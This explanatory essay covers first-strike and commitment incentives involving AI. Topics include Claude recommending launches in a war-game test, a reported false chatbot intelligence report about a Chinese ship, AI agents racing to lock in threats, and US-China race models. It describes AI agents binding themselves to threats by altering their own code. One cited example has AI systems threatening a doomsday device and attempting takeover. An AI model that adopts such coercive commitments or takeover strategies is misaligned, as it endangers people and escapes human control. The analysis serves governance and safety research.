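The language of the reasoning mattered much more than the language of the prompt. When Claude reasoned in Japanese, it often raised moral objections to a launch, which the prompt never mentioned. Even in English, it recommended a launch in one of the 13 answers that used moral vocabulary, compared with 11 of the 17 that did not. The moral reasoning may not have caused the restraint, since both may have had the same underlying cause.

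The same test also shows that such results are sensitive to small changes in the instructions. Claude recommended a launch in 40% of its answers to the English prompt when given no instruction about reasoning, and in 93% when told to write out its analysis in English. That increase is about as large as the drop from switching the reasoning to Japanese, so experiments on training text also have to control for such changes.

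### A false report about a Chinese ship

A language model can also contribute to a first move without choosing it. Lillis and Cohen (2026) described such a case for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated across the US military. It said that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme, and the military began preparing a response.

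American forces prepared to intercept and board a Chinese ship on the basis of false AI-generated intelligence. An analyst at US Special Operations Command Pacific had asked a chatbot to analyse the ship's manifest, according to Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026). Officials found the mistake shortly before the planned operation, according to Geo News' *AI-generated false intelligence nearly triggered US operation against Chinese ship* (2026). CNN's original reporting relied on four anonymous sources, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). All three articles follow that reporting, so they do not independently confirm one another.

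The chatbot did not recommend an attack, and no AI system controlled any forces. People decided to prepare the operation, but they did so in response to a false threat. Their motive was probably closer to prevention than preemption, since they aimed to stop a weapons programme from advancing and there was no sign that the ship was about to attack anyone.

Boarding the ship would have left China with all its means of retaliation. Deterrence gave limited protection because the report changed what American officials thought they would lose by waiting. Officials who would not risk Chinese retaliation to stop an ordinary cargo may risk it to stop nuclear components.

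Making analysis easier can also produce more false alarms. Suppose, for illustration, that one ship in 1,000 carries such components, and that a chatbot flags 99% of those ships and wrongly flags 1% of the others. The chatbot would be right about 99% of ships overall, but about ten of every eleven ships it flagged would be harmless. Analysts may seldom have this problem if they check only a few suspicious ships, but they will have it constantly if they run every manifest through a chatbot.

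According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. A similar rule for boarding ships would not have prevented this near miss, because humans were in control throughout. They needed an independent check of the cargo and enough time to complete it before they acted.

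## AI bargainers that commit first instead of attacking

An AI agent can gain by acting first even if it doesn't attack. Suppose two AI agents, Alice and Bob, have to divide a prize of 10. Each gets what it demands if the demands add up to no more than 10, and otherwise both get nothing. If Alice locks in a demand for 8 and Bob learns of it in time, he can accept 2 or get nothing, so he accepts 2. Alice gets 3 more than she would from an equal split because she can no longer settle for less. If getting nothing represents a war that destroys the prize, Alice has gained by threatening an attack without carrying it out.

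Bob could do the same to Alice. If both commit to demanding 8 before either learns of the other's demand, both get nothing. This is a game of chicken, like the one Baliga and Sjöström's challengers play when conflict is very damaging.

Suppose the agents split the prize equally if neither commits, and each must choose without seeing whether the other has committed. Locking in 8 is better than waiting if the other agent is less than 60% likely to do the same. In one equilibrium, each agent therefore locks in 8 60% of the time. The table shows how this percentage changes with the size of the demand.

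| Demand | Chance that each agent locks it in | Chance of a clash | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 20% | 4% | 4.8 |
| 7 | 40% | 16% | 4.2 |
| 8 | 60% | 36% | 3.2 |
| 9 | 80% | 64% | 1.8 |

The more an agent can gain by committing first, the worse both do on average. The game also has equilibria in which one agent always commits and the other always yields, but strangers may have no way to tell which of them should yield.

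Kokotajlo (2019) argued in *The Commitment Races problem* that agents who care only about future consequences have a reason to commit before thinking carefully about what to commit to. When each agent commits matters less than which one learns of the other's commitment while it can still adjust its own.

In one of Kokotajlo's examples, two AI systems each commit to punishing unfair demands, but they use different formulas for fairness. Suppose two such systems, Alice and Bob, are dividing 10 units, and Bob has no use for more than 5. The Nash bargaining solution maximizes the product of the two payoffs, which gives each agent 5. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each agent the same fraction of the most it could get, so Alice gets 6.67 and Bob gets 3.33. If Alice commits to the second formula and Bob to the first, their demands add up to 11.67 and they end up fighting, although neither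 set out to exploit the other.

Ruinous threats are fairly rare among people today, partly because giving in to one bully invites others. Kokotajlo replies that an AI could bind itself by changing its own code, that some AI systems would be harder to retaliate against, and that reputation may matter less when a single threat can be devastating. Kokotajlo presents the race to commit first as a possible problem that deserves more thought, and does not claim that disaster is likely.

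### How an AI could bind itself

A threat is hard to believe if carrying it out would hurt the party that made it. Suppose Alice and Bob are dividing 10, and Alice demands 8. Bob thinks that if he refuses, she will carry out her threat with probability *c*, leaving him with nothing, and otherwise settle for an equal split. He gets 2 by giving in and 5(1 − *c*) on average by refusing, so he gives in only if *c* is above 0.6. Any technology that raises *c* from 0.5 to 0.7 would therefore make Bob give in, and Alice would get 8 instead of the 5 she would get by settling.

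An AI agent might be able to make such a threat believable by letting others read the program that controls it. Its developers could also train it to keep a certain kind of commitment, or it could hand over the negotiation to a successor built to follow fixed instructions. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton (2022) suggests that highly capable AI systems could let their opponents inspect copies of them. Two such systems could also build a joint successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty.

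Before he commits himself, Bob would still have to check that Alice is running the program she showed him and that she can't replace it after he concedes. If her commitment depends on what he does, he also has to know how she would respond to the choices he does not make. Announcements by today's language models in games fall far short of this standard. The models tested by Shi and colleagues, for example, departed from public announcements more than half the time.

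Some commitments require less transparency. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) study promises that others can check afterwards from what each party did. A court could then punish a breach, or the offender could lose its reputation. Like a contract, such a promise does not protect against a disabling strike that leaves nobody to enforce it.

### Programs that read each other

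Commitments can also protect against a first strike. Suppose two agents play the prisoner's dilemma once, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each submits a program that can read the other's before either moves. A well-known *matching program* waits if the other program is an exact copy of itself and attacks otherwise.

| | Always wait | Always attack | Matching program |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always wait** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 | 0, 5 |
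| **Always attack** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **Matching program** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |

If both agents submit the matching program, each gets 3. An agent that switches to a program that always attacks gets only 1, because its opponent's program reads the new program and attacks in the same move. Peace therefore doesn't depend on the victim surviving long enough to retaliate. An agent also gains nothing by submitting its program first.

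However, the matching program is fragile. Two programs that behave identically but whose code differs by one character would attack each other. The agents also need time to read each other's programs before either can strike.

Bargaining is harder because the agents may want different agreements. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) describes two AI assistants that have to choose the same time for their clients to meet. The first slot is worth 3 to the first assistant's client and 1 to the second's, the second slot is worth 1 to the first client and 3 to the second, and the third slot is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, the clients can't meet and both get 0.

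Each assistant might submit a program that always chooses its client's favourite slot, hoping that the other's program will give way. If the other program will either give way or also insist, insisting is worthwhile on average whenever the chance of it giving way is above one third. If both assistants believe the chance is that high, both will insist and their clients will get nothing. Being able to read each other doesn't help the programs avoid this, because both ignore what they read.

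### The period before commitments are known

Agents may commit at different times, and some may gather information first. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, June 2026) sets out a general framework for such cases. DiGiovanni works at the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict between advanced AI systems. The model divides an encounter into the periods before and after a time *T*, when both agents first know which single program the other has committed to.

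After *T*, the programs exchange demands and state what they will do if bargaining fails, such as leaving the prize alone or starting a conflict. They either agree on compatible demands or lock in incompatible ones and do what they said they would. A program can make its demand depend on the other program. For instance, Alice's program might demand everything if it can prove that Bob's program would eventually give in, and at least half otherwise.

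Before *T*, an agent has three kinds of action:

- *Commit*: restrict the programs it may use, or choose a single one, and try to let the other agent know.
- *Observe*: open or close a channel through which it learns about the other agent's commitments.
- *Prepare*: think longer, or develop better ways to make commitments.

Bargainers can defend themselves against a rival's early commitment by closing the channel through which they would learn of it. Suppose Alice wants to use a sophisticated program but can't yet commit to it. Bob could lock in a high demand in the meantime, but this helps him only if she finds out and adjusts. By making herself unable to find out, she removes his reason to hurry. But if Bob closes his channel for the same reason, both may commit to incompatible demands without knowing it.

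A conditional commitment can remove the advantage of committing first. Suppose Alice's program accepts an equal split but refuses any demand above 5, no matter when Bob made it. If Bob knows this before he commits, he will demand 5, because demanding 8 would get him nothing. But if he commits to 8 before learning about her program, both get nothing.

DiGiovanni's follow-up, *Taboo “equilibrium”* (2026), explains why Bob might refuse to find out what Alice will demand and adjust to it. Suppose Alice has registered her program on a server where Bob can read it. She might expect anyone who looks first to probably give in, so her program could demand 8 from an agent that looked and 5 from one that didn't. Bob would then get only 2 by looking. If he demands 5 without looking, he gets 5 unless her program turns out to demand more, so he does better not to look as long as the risk of a clash is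 below 60%.

Bob has the same problem if he doesn't look but uses a program that lowers its demand whenever the two demands would clash. Alice's program can detect this and demand more. Each agent therefore has a reason to commit without looking and to make its demand inflexible, even though both could have used more flexible programs.

Agents that reason alike might avoid the clash without communicating, because each could treat its own choice as evidence of what the other will choose. DiGiovanni doubts this will always work, because two agents could share a general theory of rational choice and still have different evidence or see the situation differently.

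DiGiovanni also questions the usual assumption that each agent's strategy is the best reply to what the other will actually do. An agent that avoids information to protect its bargaining position may be wrong about its opponent. In the race to lock in 8, if each agent thinks the other is only 30% likely to commit, both commit and both get nothing. The 36% chance of a clash calculated earlier applies when the agents judge each other correctly, so a clash can be more likely when they don't.

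The framework does not predict how often AI agents would clash. It assumes that commitments are fully credible and that neither agent has private information about its strength or willingness to fight. It also covers only two agents at a time, so it leaves out the reputation an agent might earn by refusing unfair demands. Agents fight only after both programs are known, so the framework does not cover a first strike meant to stop the other side from committing.

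### Making a clash less harmful

Agents that can't be sure of avoiding a clash may still be able to agree in advance to make it less destructive. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022) proposed *safe Pareto improvements*, which are changes to the way parties bargain that leave none of them worse off, whatever strategies they would otherwise have used. For example, two countries that would have fought over a territory could instead hold a lottery that gives each the same chance of getting it as war would have.

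DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026) gives two further examples. In the first, the parties bargain as before, but if they fail to agree, they simulate a war and honour the result. The second is a *surrogate goal*, which an AI adopts to draw threats away from what it really values. For instance, it might treat a threat to run computer simulations of clouds as seriously as a threat against its owner. If threatening to simulate clouds takes slightly fewer resources, a blackmailer will make that threat instead. If the AI refuses the demand, the blackmailer simulates clouds and the owner is unharmed.

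A surrogate goal does not protect against an attacker that wants to remove the victim rather than win a concession, because such an attacker has no reason to threaten the surrogate goal.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld consider a dispute in which two countries claim a sea passage newly opened by melting ice. Each can send its navy or announce its claim diplomatically. Under the countries' agreement, each first writes down its choice, and the two choices determine a lottery over real outcomes. The table lists the first country's payoff first.

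| Choices | Without the agreement | With the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both announce | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 |
| First sends navy, second announces | 5, 0 | 5, 2 |
| First announces, second sends navy | 0, 5 | 2, 5 |
| Both send navies | −10, −10 | −4, −4 |

If only the first country writes "navy", for example, it has a two-thirds chance of controlling the whole passage, and the other country has a one-third chance. Control of the whole passage is worth more than control of the disputed part. Without the agreement, neither country would claim the whole passage, because a country that did so alone would provoke international outrage.

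Each new payoff is the old one multiplied by 0.6, plus 2. (Sauerberg and Oesterheld print −5.5 in the last row, but their formula gives −4, which the countries could achieve by tossing a coin between war and joint control.) This does not change the relative appeal of the two choices, so the countries should choose as they would have without the agreement. Neither country is then worse off, and an observer can check whether they honoured the result of the lottery.

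This holds only if the agreement doesn't change what the parties demand. Suppose Alice and Bob agree only to soften a clash, so that each gets 1 instead of 0. The table shows what happens if they still lock in 8 as often as before, and what happens if they take the softer clash into account.

| Arrangement | Chance that each locks in 8 | Chance of a clash | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 60% | 36% | 3.20 |
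| Softer clash, same behaviour | 60% | 36% | 3.56 |
| Softer clash, adjusted behaviour | 75% | 56% | 2.75 |

A softer clash makes aggressive demands less risky, so the agents make them more often and end up worse off than if they had never agreed. Economists call this *moral hazard*, which also arises when insured people take more risks.

DiGiovanni describes two possible conditions for preventing it. Under *participation independence*, an agent makes the same demand it would have made if the other side had not joined the agreement. Under *foreknowledge independence*, it makes the same demand it would have made if it had known in advance that the other side would not join. DiGiovanni leaves open whether the second condition is necessary. In the example, agents that commit 75% of the time without checking whether the other has joined meet the first condition but not the second, so the first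 condition alone does not guarantee that an agreement helps.

### Which improvement, and who would join

The parties may also disagree about which improvement to adopt. If their demands clash, Alice might propose a fallback that gives her 6 and Bob 4, while Bob proposes the reverse, so they would then have to bargain over the fallback.

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé propose *renegotiation programs* as a partial solution. Such a program first works out what would happen if both sides used their original programs. If the result is wasteful and the other program also renegotiates, each program names a set of outcomes it would accept instead. If the sets overlap, a fixed rule picks an outcome from the overlap that neither side can improve on without hurting the other. Otherwise, the original result stands.

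Under certain assumptions, each agent always does at least as well by offering a particular fallback. This guarantees each agent at least its worst payoff from any efficient outcome. An outcome is efficient if it cannot be improved for one side without hurting the other. In the meeting example, the worst such payoff is 1 for each client, so they meet in the third slot instead of missing each other.

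The guarantee is weaker than it may sound. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, a distillation of this result, gives an example in which two countries contest a territory worth 100 and each would lose 50 in a war. Because giving up the whole territory is also efficient, the guarantee is only that neither country does worse than it would by surrendering. This is valuable when war is worse than surrender, but it adds nothing in Alice and Bob's original game, where a player gets 0 from either a clash or total surrender.

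The low guarantee also makes the fallback attractive to offer. If Bob can get no more from it than he would by giving in completely, he has little reason to provoke a clash to obtain it. Alice loses nothing by offering it if bargaining succeeds, and she avoids a worse outcome if bargaining fails. If another program demands more because Alice is willing to renegotiate, her program withholds the fallback, so it doesn't reward such demands as programs that simply back down do.

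The argument assumes that the agents commit independently, that they can verify how each other's programs would have behaved in other circumstances, and that neither expects the other to punish it for offering the fallback. DiGiovanni acknowledges a problem with the last assumption. The published version offers the fallback to any program of the right general type, so an opponent could renegotiate more aggressively and still receive it. Making the offer conditional may fix this, but DiGiovanni has not yet confirmed formally that it does. An agent might also bargain harder against anyone who uses such programs, whatever their details.

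Even a successful renegotiation may not bring peace. In one of DiGiovanni's examples, two AI systems negotiate over the values of a successor. One demands half the influence, and the other demands 80% and threatens to set off a doomsday device. Their fallback is for both to attempt a takeover without the device, which is better for both of them but still a violent conflict.

AI systems or their developers might also rule out such agreements by accident. For example, a developer who forbids an AI to change its values without human approval could prevent it from adopting a surrogate goal when no human is available. DiGiovanni plans to test whether language models make commitments that would rule out later improvements, and reports that current models mostly reason poorly about the subject even when given substantial background.

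### Can the ability to commit prevent a first strike?

Clifton argues that credible commitments could remove one major cause of war. In one example, country A is tempted to attack country B because B will soon be much stronger. (Clifton calls the attack preemptive, but it is preventive in the sense used here.) B could prevent the war by committing either not to grow stronger or to compensate A later for its weaker position.

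A small commitment may be enough to remove the incentive to attack. In the preventive-war experiment by Abbink and colleagues, a binding promise of one token in the second stage, on top of the 10 available in the first, would have made peace at least as good as war for the declining player. Human players often promised too little, but AI agents might calculate the necessary offer more reliably.

But the same power would let them fight over how to divide the benefits of peace. In that game, war destroys 10 of the 20 tokens, and the rising player does better under any division that gives the declining player between 11 and 20 than it does by fighting. The declining player could lock in a demand for 19. The rising player would do better to accept the remaining 1 than to fight, since it expects to lose 1 token in a war. But if it has already locked in an offer of 11 to the declining player, they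 fight. The declining player loses nothing by taking this risk, because war is also worth 11 to it. A party with a strong first strike therefore has less to lose from making aggressive commitments.

Clifton recognizes that better commitment ability does not stop agents from locking in incompatible demands, and that a partial improvement could make war more likely by encouraging more threats. Clifton suggests a series of conditional commitments, in which agents whose first commitments clash move on to another round of bargaining. DiGiovanni's argument about flexible programs shows that the agents would need some way to stop each other from exploiting the promise of a second round.

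Commitments could be more useful against fear of an immediate attack. If both sides can verify that neither will strike first, they can keep a bargain even where Fearon's inequality would otherwise rule out any safe division. But Clifton notes that AI systems may be able to start destructive conflicts before they can inspect each other or build transparent successors. An agent that pauses to make itself more transparent may also fall behind its rivals, and some systems may be too complex to verify at all.

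An agent could gain a reason to attack if its opponent will soon be able to commit to a demand. Suppose Bob expects 5 from an equal split and could get 4 by striking Alice now, so he has no reason to strike. If he then learns that Alice will soon be able to lock in a demand for 8, his expected share falls to 2, and striking first becomes better for him. Alice could reassure him by committing to an equal split before then, but only if she can already make that promise credible.

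## Rival states and the first strike on an AI project

A government that fears its rival's progress in AI can move first by rushing to deploy a powerful system of its own or by attacking the rival's AI project. Only the attack is a first strike in the usual sense, but deploying first could have a similar effect if the system lets its owner dominate everyone else. Most models of this problem have two players, the United States and China. The prize is usually *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military work.

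### From mutual sabotage to preemptive strikes

In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, published by the research organisation RAND, Root (2026) models the race as a series of games. The first is a prisoner's dilemma played once. Both economies would grow fastest if the two countries cooperated, but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Root then adds repeated play, preemptive strikes, and "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might produce, and finds that each makes the rivalry fiercer and less stable.

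A second RAND model helps to show how this could happen. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, let each country either develop AI at a normal pace or accelerate by spending less on safety. The first to reach AGI gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If only one country accelerates, the slower one still comes first with probability *x*, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both bear a cost *c*, for instance because nobody can control the resulting system. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

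(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

The left side is what a country gains by accelerating alone, before subtracting the shared cost. If *c* exceeds this gain, the game is an assurance game, and mutual restraint is also an equilibrium.

Suppose *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is 0.25, so the gain is 2. The table uses these invented numbers to show how decisive weapons and preemptive strikes could change the result. Decisive weapons raise the winner's prize and leave the loser with nothing. A successful strike removes the rival from the race, but *c* now includes the damage from the resulting conflict.

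| Change to the game | *A* | *B* | *x* | Restraint is an equilibrium if the shared cost is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 2 | 0.25 | 2 |
| Decisive weapons | 20 | 0 | 0.25 | 5 |
| A lone strike that eliminates the rival's project | 10 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Both | 20 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Repetition usually helps to keep the peace, but it makes matters worse in Root's series. One possible reason comes from Abraham and colleagues' repeated version, in which AGI may arrive in any round and end the game. With the numbers in the first row and a shared cost of 1, lasting restraint is worth 6 to each country. A country that accelerates gets 7 on average if AGI arrives in that round. Otherwise, the rival accelerates too from then on, and each gets 5. If we ignore any profits along the way, restraint can last only while the chance of AGI arriving in a given round is no more than one half. If both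 countries know when the chance will rise above that for good, restraint unravels from that round back to the first, as it does in a game with a known end.

In Root's last game, the countries also face growing risks from misuse, misaligned AI and the spread of the technology, which could make cooperation possible. In Abraham and colleagues' model, such risks raise the shared loss, *c*. With a gain of 2 and a shared loss of 3, a country does best to hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will accelerate is below one third. If the shared loss is 20, holding back is best as long as that chance is below 90%.

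But a country that is certain its rival will accelerate gains 2 by accelerating too, however large the loss from a hurried project, because it will bear that loss either way. This assumes that two hurried projects are no more dangerous than one. If the second project added more than 2 to the loss, holding back would be the better reply.

### The suicide region

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that this is the situation both countries already face, and contrasts it with a nuclear standoff. In the standoff, a state that strikes first pays a cost *I*. With probability π, it disables its rival and wins a prize *V*. Otherwise, the rival retaliates and does damage *D*. If the state waits, it survives and gets 0. Striking is worthwhile only if the prize is larger than

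(*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/π

With *I* = 1 and *D* = 100, the prize must be worth about 12 if the strike has a 90% chance of success, 102 if it has a 50% chance, and 910 if it has a 10% chance. More destructive weapons raise all three figures, making a first strike less attractive.

In the AI race, moving first means deploying a system, and π is the chance that the system does what its owner wants. If it doesn't, disaster follows and each country loses *D*, whichever of them deployed it. Suppose the second mover gets no share of the prize. Deploying first is then worth π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*, and letting the rival deploy is worth −(1 − π)*D*. The disaster term cancels out, so deploying first is better whenever *V* is above *I*/π, even if the disaster would end civilization. With π at 0.9, this threshold is about 1.1 times *I*.

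Deploying still has a negative expected payoff until the prize reaches 12, as in the nuclear case. Tan calls the range between 1.1 and 12 the *suicide region*. In this range, each country deploys a system it expects to leave it worse off, because it expects to be even worse off if the other country deploys first. A larger *D* widens this region without discouraging either country from racing. A planner who cared about both countries would count the disaster twice and wait until the prize was worth about 23.

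The pressure to deploy first is even greater if each side believes it is more careful than the other. In the same example, a country that thinks its own system is 90% likely to be safe and its rival's 89% would deploy first even if the prize were zero. A one-point difference in the risk of a disaster that costs 100 is enough to offset the cost of deployment.

### Does the second mover get nothing?

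The nuclear formula assumes that the rival does nothing if a state waits, while the AI formula assumes that the rival deploys. Tan justifies the second assumption by saying the model describes a race already under way. But waiting would not protect a state certain of an imminent nuclear attack either, and a government unsure whether its AI rival would deploy still has something to gain by waiting.

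The table relaxes both this assumption and the assumption that the second mover gets nothing. It shows the prize at which deploying first becomes better than waiting, with *I* = 1, *D* = 100 and π = 0.9. If neither country deploys, both get 0.

| Chance that the rival deploys if the state waits | Second mover gets nothing | Second mover gets 25% of the prize | Second mover gets 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
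| 0% | 12.2 | 16.3 | 20.4 |
| 50% | 6.7 | 10.7 | 16.7 |
| 90% | 2.2 | 4.2 | 9.3 |
| 100% | 1.1 | 2.2 | 5.6 |

If the rival is certain to deploy, giving the second mover a quarter of the prize raises the threshold only from 1.1 to 2.2. By Tan's formula, the second mover would need about 48% of the prize to eliminate the suicide region. The region therefore persists under almost any unequal division, so the assumption that the winner takes everything has a limited effect. Doubt about whether the rival will deploy matters more. If the chance that it deploys falls from 100% to 50%, the threshold rises to 6.7 even when the second mover gets nothing.

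The second mover may also gain something. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that a rival with good spies could steal the leading model and catch up, if it had the skill to use and improve it. They also expect a state that is falling behind to consider sabotage or even missile strikes, so there is still a danger of war even if a decisive lead is doubtful.

Tan proposes a treaty under which the winner shares the proceeds, and a deposit that a developer forfeits if it deploys a system without a safety certificate. A deposit alone would close the region only if it were worth twice the cost of the disaster. Tan accepts that nobody could pay that much, although a smaller deposit would still help. The treaty has a commitment problem, because nobody can make the winner share unless the loser keeps some power over it, and in that case the winner has not taken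 everything.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose in *Superintelligence Strategy* that states prevent one another from seizing such a lead by threatening to sabotage any attempt. They are concerned with *superintelligence*, AI that is vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. They call the standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. The sabotage could range from covertly interfering with a model's training to physically destroying data centres.

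Such sabotage is a first strike, because building an AI system is not an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues call it preventive, which is accurate unless the rival is about to use its system to attack. The nuclear analogy is misleading about timing. Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack, whereas a state has to carry out the MAIM threat before its rival has done any harm.

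Suppose a state would lose 100 if its rival became dominant. It thinks a project has a 30% chance of making the rival dominant, and it could halve that chance by sabotage. Sabotage would then reduce its expected loss by 15, so a threat of sabotage is believable only if the state expects to lose less than that from retaliation and escalation. If the project has only a 10% chance of success, sabotage would reduce the expected loss by 5. Waiting for better evidence may give the state a stronger reason to attack, but it also gives the rival time to hide, protect or finish the project.

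The victim of sabotage would still have its armed forces, including any nuclear weapons. The ability to retaliate usually helps to keep the peace by discouraging first strikes, but here it discourages the strike that is supposed to deter the race. Mazarr of RAND argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that the threat is not credible, since neither country could carry it out without nuclear weapons. Mazarr also objects that nobody can say at what point an attack would be justified.

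Deterrence also works only if restraint protects a state from sabotage, because a country that expects sabotage even if it slows down has no reason to slow down. In Root's first game, restraint offers no protection, since each country gains by sabotaging the other whatever the other does. The proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues therefore depends on states agreeing on which projects are threatening and being able to recognize them. They also suggest building data centres far from cities, so that an attack on one would kill fewer people. This might keep a conflict limited, but it would also make attacking more tempting.

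### Reassuring a rival

A leading state could instead try to convince its rivals that they have nothing to fear. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider how the United States might do this if other governments believed it was close to a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning the ability to get its way in every area of power and to keep that position indefinitely. If those governments feared that the United States would use this advantage to threaten their survival, they might think a preventive war was worth the risk.

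This is a particularly hard commitment problem. The United States could publicly promise to respect other countries' sovereignty and stake its reputation on doing so. But a government that secretly planned to dominate its rivals would make the same promise and break it later, unless it expected to lose more by breaking the promise than it would gain from domination. American voters might not punish a broken promise to an adversary, and other countries might no longer be able to. Wealth pledged to guarantee the promise might also seem trivial after AI had transformed the economy, even if it seems large enough today.

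A government's aims may change as well. Suppose the current leaders have proved their good intentions, but there is a 5% chance each year that aggressive leaders will take over for good. The chance that this happens within ten years is about 40%. Signals about present intentions are therefore less valuable the longer the danger lasts.

Patell and Guest are more hopeful about *foreclosure guarantees*, measures that would make domination difficult or impossible. The United States could build respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that govern how its AI systems behave, or use hardware that prevents systems from acquiring certain abilities. Some of the stronger measures depend on technology that does not exist yet, and a rival would need to be able to check that they worked.

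Uncertainty makes a rival easier to reassure. The rival may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, or that it would use one aggressively. Suppose the rival would lose 100 if the United States used such an advantage against it, and could remove the danger by starting a war in which it would lose 10. It then attacks if it thinks the chance of the larger loss is above 10%. If it is sure that the United States will get the advantage, it holds off only if it thinks aggressive use is less than 10% likely. If it thinks there is a 50% chance that the advantage is possible, and a 50% chance that the United States will get it if it is, that threshold rises to 40%. Reassurance also doesn't have to last forever if the rival expects to catch up.

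### How decisive would a lead be?

Preventive war makes sense only if the leading state could soon escape retaliation. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, write that the main fears are that AI could find and destroy an opponent's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build an impenetrable missile defence. They also report Fearon's reply, from an essay in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), that the defender could use countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome.

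To disarm a nuclear state, an attacker would have to destroy almost all of its warheads. If the state had 300 and a strike destroyed 99% of them, the remaining three might be enough to destroy three cities. A nuclear-armed country that lost the AI race could therefore still deter an attack on its survival, even if it became much poorer and less influential than the winner. This makes a preventive war harder to justify, since the war could cause the destruction that the country hoped to avoid.

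Rendall and colleagues warn that even a mistaken fear could make states quick to attack in a crisis. AI capabilities are harder to measure than planes and missiles, so two governments could each expect to win a war. Goldstein sees the same danger between humans and AI. Rendall and colleagues also note that China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence. If so, an American attempt to win the race could prompt China to join it.

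*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends preparing to withstand a rival's AI-enabled weapons instead of trying to win the race or slow it down. This would give both sides less reason to act first, just as moving forces out of reach of a surprise attack does.

### When a moratorium serves both states

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) calculate when two self-interested states would pause work on superintelligence. In their model, a safe victory is worth 1, and both states lose *C* in a catastrophe. Racing improves a state's chance of winning, but if a racing state wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe. A state that pauses can still win, and its victory is always safe.

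In the main example, the loser gets nothing even if the winner's system is safe, and technological uncertainty is low. Two equally capable states each have a 50% chance of winning if both race or both pause. If only one races, its chance rises to 82%. Pausing is then the best reply to a pause if *C* is above about 1.6, and the best reply to a race if *C* is above about 8.9. Between these values, the states play an assurance game. The table shows how much suspicion each state can tolerate.

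| Cost of catastrophe (a safe victory is worth 1) | Racing pays if the expected chance that the rival races is above |
|---|---|
| below 1.6 | always pays |
| 2 | 21% |
| 3 | 52% |
| 5 | 80% |
| 8 | 97% |
| above 8.9 | never pays |

A pause is easier when victory is less valuable or when there is more uncertainty about the technology. Doubling the uncertainty lowers the two thresholds from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 2.2, because racing then gives a smaller advantage.

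In this model, a close race is also more dangerous than one with a clear leader. Suppose one state would win 88% of the time if both made the same choice. Once *C* is above about 1.4, the leader pauses whatever its rival does, since it is likely to win anyway. The weaker state still races until *C* reaches about 3.6, because cutting corners is its best chance of catching up. Above 3.6, a mutual pause is the only equilibrium. For two equal states, this is true only once *C* reaches 8.9.

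These thresholds assume that a state that pauses while its rival races still wins 18% of the time. If it could never win, racing would always be the better reply to racing, and the cost of catastrophe would cancel out as it does in Tan's model. The thresholds also assume that somebody wins safely when both pause, which is generous. If a true moratorium left both states with 0 and a lone racer was certain to win, *C* would have to exceed about 5.7, instead of 1.6, for a state to prefer keeping the moratorium.

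Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see uncontrolled AI as dangerous, citing expert warnings, opinion polls, international summits and new safety institutes. This evidence shows growing concern, but not how governments weigh a catastrophe against losing to a rival. *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) goes further, arguing that mutual restraint is already the rational choice for both countries.

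For a moratorium to hold, each government has to believe that the other has stopped. Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary moratorium partly because states would have trouble verifying and enforcing it. Tan expects inspections to help while both countries are far from a usable system, since a state that knows its rival is years behind can take its time over safety. Near the end of the race, the same inspections could reveal that the rival is about to succeed, and the state that is behind might then deploy an unsafe system at once.
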